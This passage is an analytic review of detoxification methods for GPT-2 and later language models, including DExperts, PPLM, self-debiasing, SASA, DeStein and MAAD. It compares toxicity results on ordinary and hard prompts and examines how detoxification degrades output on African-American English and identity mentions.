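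Human raters also judged DExperts less toxic more often than each alternative. For 120 of the prompts, Liu and colleagues paired continuations from the large version of DExperts with continuations from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi, making 960 pairs in all. Three crowdworkers judged each pair and could call it a tie. The margin over plain GPT-2 was only 10 percentage points, which is unsurprising because most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless under either system. The raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, so the rise in perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4 was apparently too small for readers to notice.

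### Why PPLM's benefit nearly vanished

PPLM was one of the two best methods in Gehman and colleagues' tests a year earlier, but in the new comparison it did no better than GPT-2 without detoxification. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so PPLM may have had a small benefit, but not one close to the size measured earlier. The larger number of continuations explains only part of the difference between the two results. The larger base model, the retrained classifier and the different sampling rule may explain the rest.

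Model size is not a good explanation. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) ran PPLM on the smallest GPT-2 with the original step size and 20 continuations per prompt. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM's toxicity probability was 0.337, worse than plain GPT-2's 0.234.

PPLM can still work with a new classifier. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used PPLM to steer a different base model, which required a new classifier, and reported a toxicity probability of 0.25 with 25 continuations. That base model was trained on C4, a web dataset already filtered for offensive words, so PPLM may account for only part of this result.

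The sampling rule is the most plausible remaining cause of PPLM's differing results. Both tests in which PPLM failed used nucleus sampling. The 2020 test kept only the ten most probable tokens, which by itself removes many insults after a bland opening. The evidence is indirect, because both failures also involved retrained classifiers and no study changed one factor at a time.

Tuning may have contributed. Liu and colleagues chose PPLM's step size and number of steps using only twenty prompts, because each continuation took about 25 seconds. With so few prompts, they could easily have picked a poor setting by chance. The steering did change the text, since perplexity rose about as much as it did under DExperts.

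### Hard prompts for sentiment

The toxicity test included no toxic prompts, no hard natural prompts and no triggers. Liu and colleagues designed a harder test for sentiment. They used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations for each of 100,000 short openings of web sentences, then classified each continuation as positive or negative. They kept 5,000 neutral prompts, which had each led to 12 or 13 positive continuations, 2,500 negative prompts, which had led to none, and 2,500 positive prompts, which had each led to 24 or 25.

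The negative prompts are the sentiment equivalent of hard natural prompts. They are a static test, in the sense used for triggers, because the researchers chose them based on how the undefended model behaved.

The expert and anti-expert for this test each trained on fewer than 5,000 movie reviews, and α was 3.2. The table shows the share of positive continuations when each method steered towards positive text.

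| System | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50% | 0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 53% | 9% | 142.1 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 61% | 4% | 46.0 |
| CTRL | 62% | 19% | 43.8 |
| DAPT | 77% | 14% | 30.5 |
| Positive expert alone | 80% | 44% | 64.3 |
| GeDi | 86% | 27% | 58.4 |
| DExperts, large | 94% | 36% | 45.8 |

On prompts where GPT-2 had produced no positive continuations, more than a third of DExperts' continuations were positive, but nearly two thirds were still negative. It did better than GeDi, DAPT and PPLM. On neutral prompts, 94% of its continuations were positive, so a team that tested only those prompts would have had no reason to suspect how often it failed on the negative ones.

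Only the positive expert by itself did better on negative prompts. It samples from its own nucleus, so the base model's candidates do not restrict it. This result is consistent with the limit inferred from the formula, but it could also come from the experts' tendency to steer every text towards movies, which changes the subject as well as the tone. Liu and colleagues report this tendency and attribute the high perplexity to it.

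Subtracting the anti-expert without adding an expert succeeded only 4% of the time on negative prompts. The same version had done well in the toxicity test, but this result is a reason to doubt that it would hold up on toxic prompts.

DExperts was more successful at steering in the opposite direction, making 64% of continuations of the positive prompts negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse. Detoxifying the continuation of an abusive prompt resembles the harder direction, from negative to positive.

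These percentages cannot be converted into toxicity figures. Negative text is common and often appropriate, and the sentiment test measured the average continuation instead of the worst of 25. Even the neutral prompts would score badly on a worst-case measure. If each continuation had a 94% chance of being positive, a set of 25 would include at least one negative continuation about three quarters of the time.

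### Repeating the toxicity test in 2022 and 2026

Later tests of DExperts on ordinary prompts gave conflicting results. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, DExperts lowered the toxicity probability of the smallest GPT-2 on 2,000 non-toxic prompts only from 0.234 to 0.216, a difference that could be due to chance. DAPT reached 0.139 in the same test. The paper lists the training settings for DExperts but not the steering strength, so weak steering is one possible reason for the small drop.

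Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar got the opposite result in their May 2026 replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They used the published expert and anti-expert with the smallest GPT-2 as the base model. On a subset of RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2% of the continuations from plain GPT-2 were toxic, compared with none of those from DExperts.

The rate of zero is weak evidence because the researchers drew one continuation per prompt instead of 25. At the rate of about 0.5% implied by the original study, a sample of 200 continuations would contain no toxic text about a third of the time. After seeing repetitive output, they also lowered α to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty, so their system differed slightly from the 2021 version. They did not measure perplexity, so the experiment cannot show how much fluency was lost in reducing toxicity.

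Their second test used ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Most of the hateful ones express a stereotype politely, without slurs or swear words. On prompts from this collection, 1.5% of DExperts' continuations were toxic. The failures included compliments with an insulting implication and stereotypes presented as facts. Surana and colleagues attribute them to the anti-expert, which had learned mostly from openly abusive comments. This is plausible because the ratio P⁺/P⁻ can only penalise words to which the two models assign different probabilities.

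Surana and colleagues interpret the rise from 0% to 1.5% as a gap between explicit and implicit toxicity, but the experiment does not establish this. The ToxiGen continuations could be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, so each had more chances to become toxic. They also did not run plain GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so it is unclear how much DExperts reduced toxicity on those prompts.

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough substitute for the missing baseline. It reports a toxicity probability of 0.42 for undefended GPT-2 XL on ToxiGen with 25 continuations per prompt, so at least 2% of the continuations were toxic. By comparison, 1.5% could be a modest improvement, although the model and classifier were different.

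The 1.5% figure may be too low or too high, because Perspective API can miss politely worded prejudice and tends to give higher scores to harmless text that mentions a minority group. The ToxiGen prompts were not adversarial in the strict sense, as nobody had selected or optimised them against DExperts.

DExperts also slowed generation much more in the replication than in Liu and colleagues' tests. A continuation took 2.0 seconds with DExperts and 0.2 seconds without it. Liu and colleagues had measured 0.19 to 0.33 seconds with DExperts, depending on the size of the expert and anti-expert, and 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone. Three models of equal size should take about three times as long as one, so most of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

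On ToxiGen the time rose further, to 3.2 seconds. Surana and colleagues conclude that the method does more computation on difficult prompts, but DExperts makes the same three forward passes for every token, however hostile the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the ToxiGen continuations could be 50% longer, which by itself would raise the time from 2.0 seconds to 3.0.

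## Results on toxic and hard natural prompts since 2021

Liu and colleagues tested how well DExperts reduced toxicity, but only on non-toxic prompts. Later studies also tested DExperts and newer methods on openly toxic and hard natural prompts. Most methods cut toxicity by a smaller percentage on these prompts. Even the most effective method in each recent comparison produced at least one toxic continuation for 11% to 45% of these prompts. The main tests all used fixed sets of prompts, without optimised triggers.

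### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, proposed a method that needs no second model, classifier or training data. GPT-2 processes each prompt once as it stands and again after an introduction announcing that the text contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. The introduction makes toxic words likelier, and the program scales down every word whose probability has risen. If p(w) is a word's ordinary probability and p′(w) its probability after the introduction, then

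new weight = p(w) × exp(λ · min(0, p(w) − p′(w)))

where λ is the steering strength. Suppose the introduction raises an insult from 0.30 to 0.40. At λ = 10, the program multiplies its weight by 0.37. At λ = 50 the formula gives 0.007, but Schick and colleagues never multiplied by less than 0.01. Words that the introduction does not make likelier keep their weight. In the main test they used six introductions at once, for toxicity, threats, profanity and similar attributes, and penalised each word according to the one that raised it most.

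Asking for toxic text in order to avoid it made sense because language models of the time handled negation poorly. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, later tried the direct approach, putting a safety instruction before the prompt. On prompts about disability, their longer instruction raised GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.41 to 0.53.

Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on the 1,225 hard natural prompts that had led five undefended models to produce extremely toxic text. Perplexity here measures how well each system predicts Wikipedia text.

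| System | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | not published |
| DAPT | 51.5% | 18.8 |

At its highest strength, self-debiasing halved toxicity and raised perplexity by 22%. When human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts, toxicity fell from 39.0% to 19.7% and fluency rose slightly. The comparison is probably unfair to DAPT, since Schick and colleagues fine-tuned on only 10,000 documents, while the 2020 study used about 150,000.

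The 29.5% also comes from one continuation per prompt, not the worst of 25. Each system wrote that continuation using beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of drawing words at random. With 25 random draws per prompt, more prompts would probably have failed.

Self-debiasing should be weak on the hardest prompts because of its formula. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if an insult already has a probability of 0.95, the introduction can raise it by at most 0.05. At λ = 10, the program then multiplies the insult's weight by at least 0.61, which hardly matters for such a likely word. In one published example, where the prompt breaks off inside a quoted threat, GPT-2 XL wrote the same continuation with and without self-debiasing. An attacker could search for triggers that make abuse nearly certain, but Schick and colleagues did not test any.

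### Fine-tuning models of up to 530 billion parameters

DAPT fine-tunes a model on clean web pages. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, instead fine-tuned each model on text it had generated. They generated 100,000 documents with each model, kept the half that Perspective API scored as least toxic, and trained the model on those for three passes. In the most effective version, the model generated these documents by continuing its own cleanest earlier texts.

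The comparison between this method and DAPT used five models trained on the same data. The table gives toxicity probabilities on the full RealToxicityPrompts set, with 25 continuations per prompt.

| Parameters | Toxic prompts: undefended | DAPT | Self-generated text | Non-toxic prompts: undefended | DAPT | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 88% | 72% | 69% | 48% | 28% | 19% |
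| 357 million | 90% | 78% | 77% | 49% | 33% | 24% |
| 1.3 billion | 90% | 79% | 77% | 51% | 33% | 26% |
| 8.3 billion | 89% | 79% | 76% | 50% | 35% | 28% |
| 530 billion | 88% | 82% | 80% | 51% | 39% | 32% |

Models of different sizes were almost equally toxic before detoxification, but larger models were harder to detoxify. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity remaining after training on self-generated text increased steadily with model size. The trend was weaker on toxic prompts, where the three middle-sized models had nearly the same toxicity. The largest model was also trained at half the learning rate of the others, so each training step changed it less, which may partly explain its poor result.

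More training made the largest model slightly less toxic. Doubling the self-generated text lowered the model's toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 80% to 78%. Training for five passes instead of three lowered it to 76%, but average accuracy on nine language tasks fell to 58.8%, compared with 64.6% for the undefended model.

Wang and colleagues then combined fine-tuning with steering during generation, using the model with 1.3 billion parameters.

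| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 51% | 54.3% |
| Self-generated text | 77% | 26% | 54.4% |
| DExperts | 47% | 11% | 46.2% |
| Both | 40% | 7% | 44.9% |
| Rejection sampling | 78% | 28% | 54.3% |
| Self-generated text and rejection sampling | 58% | 11% | 54.4% |

The combination with DExperts had the lowest toxicity, but its accuracy fell below the 46.7% scored by the undefended model with 126 million parameters.

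Rejection sampling draws up to four continuations and returns the first that Perspective API rates non-toxic, or the least toxic if all four fail. Its 78% on toxic prompts is surprisingly high. If every toxic prompt were equally risky, about 9% of continuations would be toxic, and all four would be toxic less than once in 10,000 attempts. Many of these prompts must therefore produce toxic text about half the time or more. Estimates that assume equal risk badly understate the danger of the worst prompts.

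### DAPT, GeDi and DExperts on the same prompts

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the main methods from 2020 and 2021 in *DESTEIN*, using GPT-2 Large with 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. They rescored the prompts with a newer version of Perspective API before sorting them, which should have removed many harmless sentences from the toxic group. Their method, DeStein, adds a fixed vector to the output of each attention head, a unit the model uses to draw on earlier text. To find these vectors, they had GPT-4 rewrite 20 toxic texts politely and averaged the differences in GPT-2's activations between the toxic and polite versions.

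| System | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Cut on toxic prompts | Cut on non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.839 | 0.296 | – | – |
| GeDi | 0.445 | 0.184 | 47% | 38% |
| DAPT | 0.418 (inferred) | 0.104 | 50% | 65% |
| DExperts | 0.158 | 0.021 | 81% | 93% |
| DeStein | 0.111 | 0.012 | 87% | 96% |

The published value of 0.600 for DAPT on toxic prompts conflicts with the study's average over both groups, which implies 0.418. The lower value is also more consistent with the other methods' scores. If 0.600 is correct, DAPT reduced the score on toxic prompts by only 28%.

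GeDi is the only method here with a larger percentage cut on toxic prompts. This may come from a mismatched comparison, because its base model was GPT-2 XL, not GPT-2 Large.

DExperts did far better than in the 2022 study, where its toxicity probability on toxic prompts was still 47%. The base models, the experts' training data and the version of Perspective API all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Fluency also fell sharply. On toxic prompts, perplexity rose from 29.6 to 81.9 with DExperts and to 41.0 with DeStein.

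DeStein's results varied between larger models. On toxic prompts, it cut the toxicity probability from 0.833 to 0.306 for Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, but only from 0.900 to 0.660 for OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model. It worked well for OPT-6.7B on non-toxic prompts, where the probability fell from 0.422 to 0.104. Li, Jiang and colleagues did not run an optimised attack on any of these systems.

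### UniDetox, SASA and MAAD

UniDetox makes one small training set that can detoxify many models. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generated text from tokens that the original model rated more likely than the toxic copy did. This resembles DExperts with only an anti-expert, except that the generated text becomes training data for other models.

One study tested a detoxification method on ToxiGen, whose prompts mostly express prejudice politely, and scored the output with a classifier called Detoxify. For groups covered by the method's hate speech data, Llama-2 7B's toxicity probability fell from 0.58 to 0.29. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, also fell, from 41.7% to 36.3%, and its output became more repetitive. A lower learning rate reduced the repetition but left the toxicity probability at 0.55. The main experiments did not include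 an optimised attack.

Self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), from Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, uses the model's own internal representation of the text. A linear classifier, fitted to Jigsaw comments, divides that space into a toxic and a non-toxic side. For each candidate token, SASA measures how far the text would lie on the non-toxic side if that token came next. With z for the logits and m for these distances, it samples from

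softmax(z + β · softmax(m))

where β is the steering strength. The inner softmax gives numbers between 0 and 1, so no logit rises by more than β.

SASA lowered Llama-2 7B's toxicity probability from 0.190 to 0.021 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.974 to 0.447 on hard natural prompts, where perplexity rose from 5.3 to 7.2. Stronger steering would probably not have helped much on the hard prompts, since raising β from 300 to 500 lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.468 to 0.447. One possible reason is that SASA adjusts only the tokens in the base model's nucleus and, like DExperts, cannot choose a harmless word if the nucleus contains none.

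Ko and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. Without SASA, it produced toxic text for 89% of the hard prompts, so this training gave little protection when the model was continuing a text. SASA reduced the figure to 17%. The researchers suggest that the instruction-tuned model represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to steer. They also used AttaQ, a fixed set of questions meant to provoke harmful answers, but their main experiments did not optimise prompts against SASA.

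In *From Chaos to Cure*, Shang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced MAAD, which uses a second model with about a billion parameters to correct the base model's continuation. To train the second model, they located the toxic words in each prompt, had ChatGPT replace them, and generated a new continuation from the cleaned prompt. This teaches the second model to respond as if the prompt had been polite.

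On the 5,000 most toxic prompts Shang and colleagues selected, MAAD lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.921 to 0.243. DeStein came second with 0.383, followed by UniDetox with 0.418, GeDi with 0.516, DExperts with 0.525 and DAPT with 0.582. MAAD's perplexity was also lower than that of plain GPT-2 XL. However, its training prompts came from the same dataset as the test prompts, which may have given it an advantage over methods trained on other text. Shang and colleagues did not run an optimised attack, so it is unknown whether a trigger could get past both the base model and the corrector.

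In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steer selected attention heads and report a smaller gain, at most 5.34% more toxicity reduction than the methods they compared theirs with. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) argue that most detoxification methods are surface-level fixes that jailbreaks can easily circumvent, a claim that tests on fixed toxic prompts cannot settle.

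### How much the reductions shrink

The next table compares toxicity probabilities before and after detoxification. The easier prompts are non-toxic, except for UniDetox and MAAD, where they are a random sample. The harder prompts are openly toxic, except for SASA, where they are the hard natural prompts.

| Method and base model | Easier prompts | Harder prompts | Cut on easier | Cut on harder |
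|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated text, 126 million parameters | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.88 → 0.69 | 60% | 22% |
| Self-generated text, 530 billion parameters | 0.51 → 0.32 | 0.88 → 0.80 | 37% | 9% |
| DExperts, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.51 → 0.11 | 0.90 → 0.47 | 78% | 48% |
| DeStein, OPT-6.7B | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.90 → 0.66 | 75% | 27% |
| UniDetox, GPT-2 XL | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.92 → 0.42 | 64% | 55% |
| SASA, Llama-2 7B | 0.19 → 0.02 | 0.97 → 0.45 | 89% | 54% |
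| MAAD, GPT-2 XL | 0.58 → 0.07 | 0.92 → 0.24 | 88% | 74% |

In every row, the percentage reduction in toxicity is smaller on the harder prompts, by 9 to 48 percentage points. In absolute terms the results are mixed. SASA removed 17 percentage points on the easier prompts and 53 on the harder ones, because there was more toxicity to remove. Fine-tuning the largest model removed 19 points on the easier prompts but 8 on the harder ones.

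As with DAPT in 2020, some of the shrinkage comes from the worst-of-25 measure. If prompts within each group were equally risky, SASA would have cut the share of toxic continuations by about 90% on the easier prompts and 83% on the harder ones, a much smaller gap. For the 530-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 46% and 23%, so fine-tuning apparently did lose much of its effect on toxic prompts. These estimates are rough because prompts vary widely in risk.

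When someone can choose the prompt, the toxicity that remains after detoxification matters more than the percentage reduction. Under SASA, the toxicity probability rose from 2% on ordinary prompts to 45% on hard natural prompts, without any prompt optimisation.

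## Loss of quality on African-American English and identity mentions in 2021

Stronger steering removes more abuse, but it can also remove harmless language. In April 2021, Xu, Pathak and colleagues reported in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that detoxifying GPT-2 made it worse at handling harmless text. The loss was largest on African-American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and on text with identity mentions, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group. The team included Eric Wallace, who had led the 2019 trigger study, and two of the researchers behind RealToxicityPrompts. A different team wrote *Leashing the Inner Demons*.

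### Perplexity on paired tweets

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Medium, which the 2019 PPLM paper also used, with four methods: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. Output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one that PPLM's classifier scores as least toxic. They trained all four methods on Civil Comments, the Jigsaw dataset that DExperts also used. They left out comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, so that mostly clear cases remained.

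The test texts came from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020). Groenwold and colleagues took 2,019 tweets that a dialect model rated as at least 99.9% likely to be AAE and paid crowdworkers to rewrite each one in the variety that Xu and colleagues call White-Aligned English (WAE). Native AAE speakers checked a sample of 156 pairs and judged that 90% had the same meaning. A difference between the two versions of a tweet should therefore come mostly from how it is written rather than its subject.

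Xu and colleagues used Perspective API to separate toxic from non-toxic pairs. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing at least one of 26 words for minority groups. They measured each model's perplexity on these human-written tweets, without generating any text. They left output filtering out of this test because it acts only after GPT-2 has finished writing and doesn't change the model's probabilities.

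The other three methods substantially raised perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended. They also raised it on non-toxic WAE tweets, and by a larger factor on AAE and identity mentions. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and 4.3 on identity mentions.

Xu and colleagues varied GeDi's steering strength, ω. With no steering, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. As ω increased, the ratio rose to nearly 400.

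GPT-2 handled AAE poorly even before detoxification. When Groenwold and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 the first part of both versions of each tweet, human judges rated the WAE continuation higher in quality in 54.5% of comparisons and the AAE continuation higher in 32.8%. The threefold gap in perplexity before detoxification may overstate the effect of dialect, because the crowdworkers who wrote the WAE versions also expanded acronyms and tidied the grammar.

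### Human judgements of the continuations

Perplexity on existing tweets is an indirect measure of the quality of generated text, so Xu and colleagues also had people judge that text. They used the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets as prompts and generated 30 tokens after each. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation from plain GPT-2 with one from a randomly chosen detoxification method, judging toxicity, fluency, topicality (whether the continuation follows sensibly from the prompt) and style.

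All four methods produced less toxic text than plain GPT-2. But more than 80% of annotators found GeDi less topical, and annotators rated every method except DAPT less fluent. Quality was worse on AAE prompts by every measure, and topicality fell most. Annotators preferred GeDi's continuation for topicality half as often on AAE prompts as on WAE prompts. In a published example, the prompt was an AAE story about confronting a man, and GeDi continued it with a nonsensical phrase about visitors.

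Plain GPT-2 was the baseline for both dialects, so its weakness on AAE cannot explain the difference. If anything, that weakness should have made GPT-2 easier for the detoxified models to match on AAE.

The sample was small, however. If each prompt appeared with only one method, each method had about a dozen prompts per dialect. The crowdworkers may also have been unfamiliar with AAE, which would make their ratings of style and topicality less reliable.

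Xu and colleagues conclude that detoxified models perform poorly at both understanding and writing AAE, which could force AAE speakers to switch to WAE. The evidence for GeDi mainly concerns writing, because GeDi changes only how the next word is chosen. DAPT and PPLM could also affect how the model processes a prompt.

### Why classifiers treat dialect and group names as toxic

Xu and colleagues trace the loss to two biases in toxicity data. Annotators who do not know AAE mislabel harmless AAE as abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so group names are overrepresented in toxic text even when every label is correct. A classifier trained on such data learns to associate dialect words and group names with toxicity, and a detoxification method then steers GPT-2 away from them.

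*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence for annotation bias. In two widely used collections of tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African-American English (AAE) correlated with the labels "offensive" (r = 0.42) and "abusive" (r = 0.35). Classifiers trained on these collections reproduced the pattern. One wrongly marked 46.3% of harmless AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of harmless tweets in white-aligned English (WAE). The other wrongly marked 26.0% of harmless AAE tweets and 4.5% of harmless WAE tweets as abusive. Perspective API gave two harmless AAE phrases toxicity scores of 90% and 95%, but scored their equivalents in general American English at 6% and 7%.

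A correlation could also arise if the AAE tweets in these collections really were more abusive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they changed only what annotators were told. Without extra information, annotators said in 42.5% of judgements that an AAE tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the task pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked them to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that labels given to AAE tweets without context are unstable, but it doesn't establish which answers were right, because some annotators may have changed theirs to avoid seeming prejudiced.

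Swear words alone do not explain the bias. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) trained a classifier on each of five datasets, and all five classifiers flagged AAE tweets more often than WAE tweets. Comparing only tweets that shared a suspicious keyword usually narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Identity mentions illustrate the second bias. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If that share also holds for the training data, then

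P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A classifier that marked every comment containing "gay" as toxic would have been right more often than not on this data, but it would also flag "I am a gay man". The data needs more harmless uses of the word. Correcting labels would not solve this problem, because most of them may already be correct.

### How much of the loss comes from domain shift

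The two biases are real, but Xu and colleagues did not isolate their effect on GPT-2. They trained the methods on comments and tested them on tweets, and they acknowledge that this change of domain explains part of the loss. It could account for much of PPLM's factor of 2.1 on WAE. It does not by itself explain why AAE fared worse, because both versions of each pair are tweets. But AAE may differ more from the training comments than WAE does, so fine-tuning on comments could reduce quality more on AAE even if every label were correct. Xu and colleagues could have tested this for DAPT by fine-tuning another copy of GPT-2 on randomly chosen comments, but they did not.

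The identity-mention result is less controlled than the dialect result because the 1,000 tweets that name identity groups have no matched versions without those names. They may therefore also differ from the WAE tweets in subject and style.

DAPT was at a particular disadvantage in 2021 because the model was trained on comments, whereas in 2020 Gehman and colleagues had used clean web pages similar to GPT-2's original training data. Training on comments moves the model farther from its starting point, so the 2021 results probably overstate the harm done by the original version.

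A later experiment shows how much domain shift can affect perplexity. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which are neither written in AAE nor abusive. Plain GPT-2 Large scored 22.8, while the same model with DExperts scored 45,707. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to the expert and anti-expert, which were trained on online comments.

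DExperts still wrote readable text. In the same study, human judges rated its fluency at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for plain GPT-2. A few very improbable words can make perplexity on human text enormous, but a model can avoid those words and still write fluently. High perplexity therefore means the model has become unlikely to write in a certain way, but it does not measure how useful the model's own text is.

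Xu and colleagues reduced GeDi's strength from its usual ω = 30 to 0.3 for the comparison with PPLM and DAPT because its perplexity was nearly infinite at the usual setting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how GeDi performed as people used it. The human evaluation is more relevant because it apparently kept the original settings.

Yang and colleagues repeated the dialect test with GPT-2 Large and all 2,019 pairs, generating 25 continuations per prompt. This time they measured the perplexity of the generated text. The table includes two versions of their method, UDDIA, which adjusts a small number of GPT-2's parameters during generation. If the text has high perplexity, UDDIA generates it again with a weaker adjustment.

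| System | Perplexity after WAE | Perplexity after AAE | Toxicity probability, WAE | Toxicity probability, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 26.6 | 60.2 | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| DAPT | 38.2 | 51.4 | 40.8% | 48.9% |
| DExperts | 33.8 | 73.1 | 18.2% | 29.8% |
| UDDIA, toxicity only | 22.6 | 28.2 | 21.1% | 33.1% |
| UDDIA, toxicity and racial bias | 22.6 | 47.0 | 10.2% | 23.9% |

By this measure, detoxification did not widen the relative gap. Perplexity after AAE prompts was 2.3 times as high as after WAE prompts for plain GPT-2, 2.2 times for DExperts and 1.3 times for DAPT. This is consistent with the 2021 result, because Xu and colleagues measured whether the model would still predict AAE, while Yang and colleagues measured whether its answers were predictable. A model that answers an AAE prompt in WAE can produce low-perplexity text. UDDIA's text may have low perplexity for the same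 reason, since trying again after high perplexity favours wording that is more probable under GPT-2. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the continuations kept the prompt's dialect.

Toxicity also remained higher after African-American English (AAE) prompts than after White-Aligned English (WAE) prompts under every method. Some of that difference may be spurious, because Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of AAE. Using a different base model, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also found that detoxification reduced coverage of AAE more than of WAE.

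### Attempts to correct the classifiers

The causal account suggests correcting the classifier or its data before using either to detoxify a model. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing overrepresented identity terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. Their measure of how much the false-positive rate varied between terms fell from 74.1 to 52.9, and overall accuracy barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages gave 77.7, so the improvement came from the choice of passages and not from the extra data alone.

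Dialect was harder to correct. Three studies tried different approaches:

- Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a second network to guess the dialect from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet. They then trained the classifier to make that guess fail.
- Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several existing techniques, including training on only the hardest third of the examples. They also had GPT-3 translate toxic-labelled AAE tweets into WAE and changed the label if a classifier found the translation harmless.
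- Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, trained a network to mask words whose connection with toxicity differed between dialects, so that the classifier relied on the remaining words.

The table gives the share of harmless tweets that each classifier wrongly marked as toxic or offensive, before and after correction.

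| Remedy | Identity mentions | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, first collection | not measured | 20.9% → 17.7% |
| Xia and colleagues, second collection | not measured | 38.3% → 42.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, hardest third | 10.2% → 6.3% | 16.8% → 13.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, changed labels | not published | 16.8% → 12.7% |
| Chuang and colleagues, dialect version | 8.4% → 3.4% | 16.9% → 14.0% |

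The remedies helped more with identity mentions than with dialect. In the dataset where Xia and colleagues' method failed, annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones in the test set. The error rates in all the studies probably understate the problem, because when an annotator has mislabelled a harmless AAE tweet as toxic, a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

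Changing the labels worked best for AAE, which supports the idea that annotation bias is a major cause. Zhou and colleagues changed the labels on 954 of the AAE tweets labelled toxic, about 12%, and agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. The classifier still flagged a larger share of tweets by African-American authors (10.6%, down from 12.6%) than by white authors (6.9%, down from 7.2%). The researchers warn against using their GPT-3 translations in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and could introduce toxicity of its own.

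Simple fixes can make the bias worse. When Chuang and colleagues deleted the listed swear words and group names before training and testing, false positives on tweets with identity mentions rose from 8.4% to 18.3%. A version of their method that targeted those words instead of dialect fixed the identity errors but raised false positives on AAE from 16.9% to 19.6%. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) warns that removing the influence of such words entirely can reduce accuracy, because they sometimes help identify abuse.

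None of these studies used the corrected classifier to detoxify a language model, so they do not show how much of GPT-2's loss of quality better data would have prevented. The GPT-2 results are old, but researchers still find dialect bias in systems that judge text. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined it in reward models, which score answers during the training of chat models, and *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 language models as annotators of paired AAE and WAE texts.

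### Why resisting hard prompts raises the cost

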